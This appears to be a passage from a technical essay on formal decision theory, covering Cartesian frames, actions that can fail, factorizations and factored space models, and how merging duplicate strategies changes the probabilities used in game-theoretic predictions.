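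A memory of one's own action can be valuable if the action depended on something since forgotten. In *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems*, Carey, Lee and Evans (2024) give an example in which the agent sees a coin at its first decision and must match it at the second, when it remembers only its first action. It can always match the coin by copying it at the first decision and repeating that action at the second. Without the memory, it can match only half the time. Yosef did the same thing when he wrote his second digit as a note to himself. The previous criterion doesn't cover this example because the diagram isn't soluble and the link comes from a decision. Carey and colleagues proved that one condition in a more general criterion, by Lee and Bareinboim, is necessary, but left open whether the whole criterion is complete. So even with a fully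 drawn diagram, one may lack a complete test for what a forgetful agent needs to know.

### Actions that sometimes fail

Rare events affect control as severely as they affect observation. Suppose a gale may destroy her umbrella as soon as she steps outside. If she doesn't look at the weather first, her table is C₁ with two extra columns:

| | r | s | r, gale | s, gale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **carry** | ur | us | nr | ns |
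| **don't carry** | nr | ns | nr | ns |

She can still ensure that she has no umbrella, but she can't prevent that outcome. Now that a gale is possible, she no longer controls whether she has an umbrella, or anything else. This is true whether gales come every week or once in a million years, because control requires every column to contain both outcomes.

The mouse on the ice has less control, because it can slip and move opposite to the direction it chose. Both of its rows contain both positions, so it can neither ensure nor prevent ending up on the right. Again, the frame is the same whether the mouse slips a quarter of the time or almost never.

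Nearly any real action can conceivably fail. If a modeller includes every possible failure, the agent in the frame will usually control very little. To avoid this, the modeller has to leave out failures that seem too unlikely to matter, and so relies on probabilities that the frame doesn't record.

One possible repair is to replace certainty with a threshold. Marks (2024), in *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations*, extends Cartesian frames to worlds with many agents, as part of a mathematical model of language models. In this model an event S is *manageable* if some option gives it at least a probability θ in every environment state:

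there is an a ∈ A with P(a·e ∈ S) ≥ θ for every e ∈ E

Marks introduces the notion for an agent whose results depend on how other agents behave, but it can also apply to gales. In an ordinary frame it changes nothing, because each cell contains one world and the probability is always 0 or 1. So the gale has to move from the columns into the cells. If the probability of a gale is 1 per cent, the cell for carrying the umbrella in rain becomes "ur with probability 0.99, nr with probability 0.01". Having an umbrella and not having one are then both manageable with θ at 0.95. The mouse, which slips a quarter of the time, can manage either position if θ is 0.7 but neither if θ is 0.8.

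Under the original definitions, a row that lies wholly inside S and wholly inside T also lies inside "S and T". The threshold weakens this logic, because an option that makes S and T each 90 per cent likely may make them only 80 per cent likely to happen together. The modeller also has to decide which uncertainties belong in the cells. If the cells include the weather too, a dry day is manageable at θ = 0.7 whatever the agent does. Marks leaves the definition of observability exact, so rain remains unobservable to someone with a 99 per cent forecast.

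### Columns without factors

Assigning a probability to each column of F is enough to calculate the value of the forecast, but it doesn't restore the variables. Column labels such as "R, s" suggest that each column combines a forecast with a kind of weather, but this structure isn't part of the definition of a frame.

Three yes-or-no questions distinguish the columns: whether it rains, whether the forecast is rain, and whether the forecast is right. The answers to any two determine the column and so the third answer. There are therefore three ways to arrange the four columns in a two-by-two grid. *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* calls such an arrangement a *factorization*. Formally, a factorization is a set of partitions, each with more than one part, such that if you choose one part from each partition, the chosen parts always share exactly one element. A set of four elements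 has four factorizations, these three and a trivial one with a single partition, while a set of eight has 1,681.

Which arrangement suits the forecast depends on the probabilities:

| Pair of variables | Independent at 80% accuracy? | Independent at 50% accuracy? |
|---|---|---|
| Weather, and whether the forecast is right | yes | yes |
| Weather and forecast | no | yes |
| Forecast, and whether the forecast is right | no | no |

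The bare table can't settle any of these answers, because at most it shows which combinations are possible. A missing combination can prove that two variables are dependent, as when the forecast is never wrong, but they may still be dependent if every combination appears. The table also can't show conditional independence, which d-separation relies on.

Dividing the columns into factors helps when someone wants to change one thing without changing the rest. Suppose a new satellite raises the forecast's accuracy from 80 to 90 per cent. If each column combines the weather with whether the forecast is right, only the probabilities of a right or wrong forecast change, and rain still has probability 0.3. In Pearl's terms, the factors show which mechanisms are separate. Four unstructured columns with four probabilities don't show that the satellite leaves the probability of rain unchanged.

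Merging identical columns can destroy factors that the modeller started with. The 18 columns of the textbook's forecast frame came from three independent factors: the weather, the forecast for wet weather and the forecast for dry weather. Merging leaves six columns, and no arrangement of the six into two independent factors fits the textbook's probabilities. The table with the meteor, C₃, has three columns, which can't be split into factors because three is prime. To make the meteor independent of the weather, a modeller would need separate columns for a meteor in the rain and a meteor in the sun, but merging would combine them because they are identical.

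### Restoring the factors

Pearl's method starts from a list of variables, and that list may be wrong. *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* gives the example of a doctor who misidentifies a symptom and then reasons about the wrong variables. One could instead consider every variable definable on a set of possibilities, but many of these are fixed functions of one another, and causal graphs handle such variables badly.

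*Factored space models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which no graph of the variables captures exactly the right independences. The variables are several measurements, their average, and a noisy reading of that average. The measurements add no information about the reading once someone knows the average, and the average adds none once someone knows the measurements, because they determine it. From these two facts, the rules of d-separation would imply that the reading is independent of the measurements and the average, which is false. The same problem is likely to arise for frames, where every set of worlds counts as an event and "rainy or cold" has the same status as "rainy".

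A *factored space model* avoids the problem by starting with the factors instead of a graph. Its possibilities are all the combinations of some factors' values, and a rule gives the observation that results from each one. The *history* of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines it. Two variables are *structurally independent* if their histories don't overlap. *Structural time* orders variables by the rule used for Yosef's digits. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that two variables are structurally independent exactly when they are independent under every probability distribution that makes the factors independent. They extend the definitions and the theorem to independence given a third variable.

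Any causal graph can be converted into such a model by giving each node one factor for every combination of its parents' values. For the umbrella forecast, the factors are the weather, the forecast that would go out if it rained, and the forecast that would go out if it didn't. Weather depends only on the first factor and Forecast depends on all three, so Weather comes before Forecast. In general, one node comes before another exactly when a directed path leads from the first to the second.

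This version also distinguishes lasting independence from coincidence. If the forecast is 80 per cent accurate in both rain and sun, whether it is right is independent of whether it rains. But both variables depend on the weather factor, so they aren't structurally independent. If the forecaster gets slightly better at predicting rain than sun, the independence disappears.

A frame can be written in this form, with the row and the column as two factors and the resulting world as the observation. In C₁, where she doesn't look, the row alone determines whether she has the umbrella and the column alone determines whether it rains, so the two are structurally independent. In C₂, where she looks first, whether she has the umbrella depends on both the row and the column, so rain comes before the umbrella in structural time, the same order that the information link gives.

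The same method goes wrong in the example with the gale. She doesn't look at the weather, but the column now affects whether she has an umbrella, because it determines whether there is a gale. Rain therefore seems to come before the umbrella, as if she had looked. The row and the column alone are too few factors to distinguish information from interference. Correcting this requires splitting the column into two factors, the weather and the wind. Rain then depends only on the weather, and having the umbrella depends on the row and the wind, so neither comes before the other.

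This is not a complete theory of agency. The definitions of factor, history and structural time don't involve options or decisions, and someone still has to specify which factors belong to the agent. *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* applies its factors to agents through the revised definition of observation used earlier for the transparent Newcomb problem. Factored space models generalise the causal side of influence diagrams more than the choice side. They also treat every factor as a source of randomness, so if a row is a factor, its options need probabilities, which raise a new question about merging.

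### When duplicates have probabilities

Merging identical columns is harmless if the merged column gets the sum of their probabilities. In the version of the textbook's forecast with a twenty-position dial, 12 positions give the forecast "rainy" on a wet day. Someone who merged the columns and then treated the remaining ones as equally likely would expect that forecast on one wet day in three instead of three in five.

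Rows can cause the same mistake when someone else has to predict the agent's choice. Battigalli's *Reduced strategies and cognitive hierarchies in the extensive and normal form* (2026) describes a game in which player 1 can either take 2 for each player or trust player 2. If trusted, player 2 can stop, which gives both players nothing, or continue and then choose between 7 for each player and nothing for either.

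Player 2 has four strategies, and the two that refuse to continue are duplicates. Suppose player 1 expects player 2 to pick one of the four at random. Only one leads to the 7, so trusting is worth 7/4 on average, and player 1 should take the 2. Merging the duplicates leaves three strategies. If player 1 treats these three as equally likely, trusting is worth 7/3 on average, so player 1 should trust.

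Battigalli shows that the change comes entirely from the new probabilities. If the merged strategy keeps the combined probability of one half, trusting is again worth 7/4. Equal probabilities stay equal after merging only when every group of duplicates has the same size. That was the case for the woman who saw both the sky and an accurate gauge, since her sixteen policies formed four groups of four. Here, the groups have sizes 2, 1 and 1.

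The mismatch can grow with the number of moves. In the centipede game, two players take turns to stop or pass. A player with three turns who chooses at random from the full list of strategies plans to stop at the first opportunity with probability 1/2, at the second with probability 1/4 and at the third with probability 1/8. If the player chooses at random from the merged list instead, each of these plans has probability 1/4, as does the plan never to stop. Battigalli reports that Hu and colleagues found a related difference in how people play this kind of game. Those who chose from the full list behaved much like those who moved turn by turn, while those who chose from the merged list behaved significantly differently.
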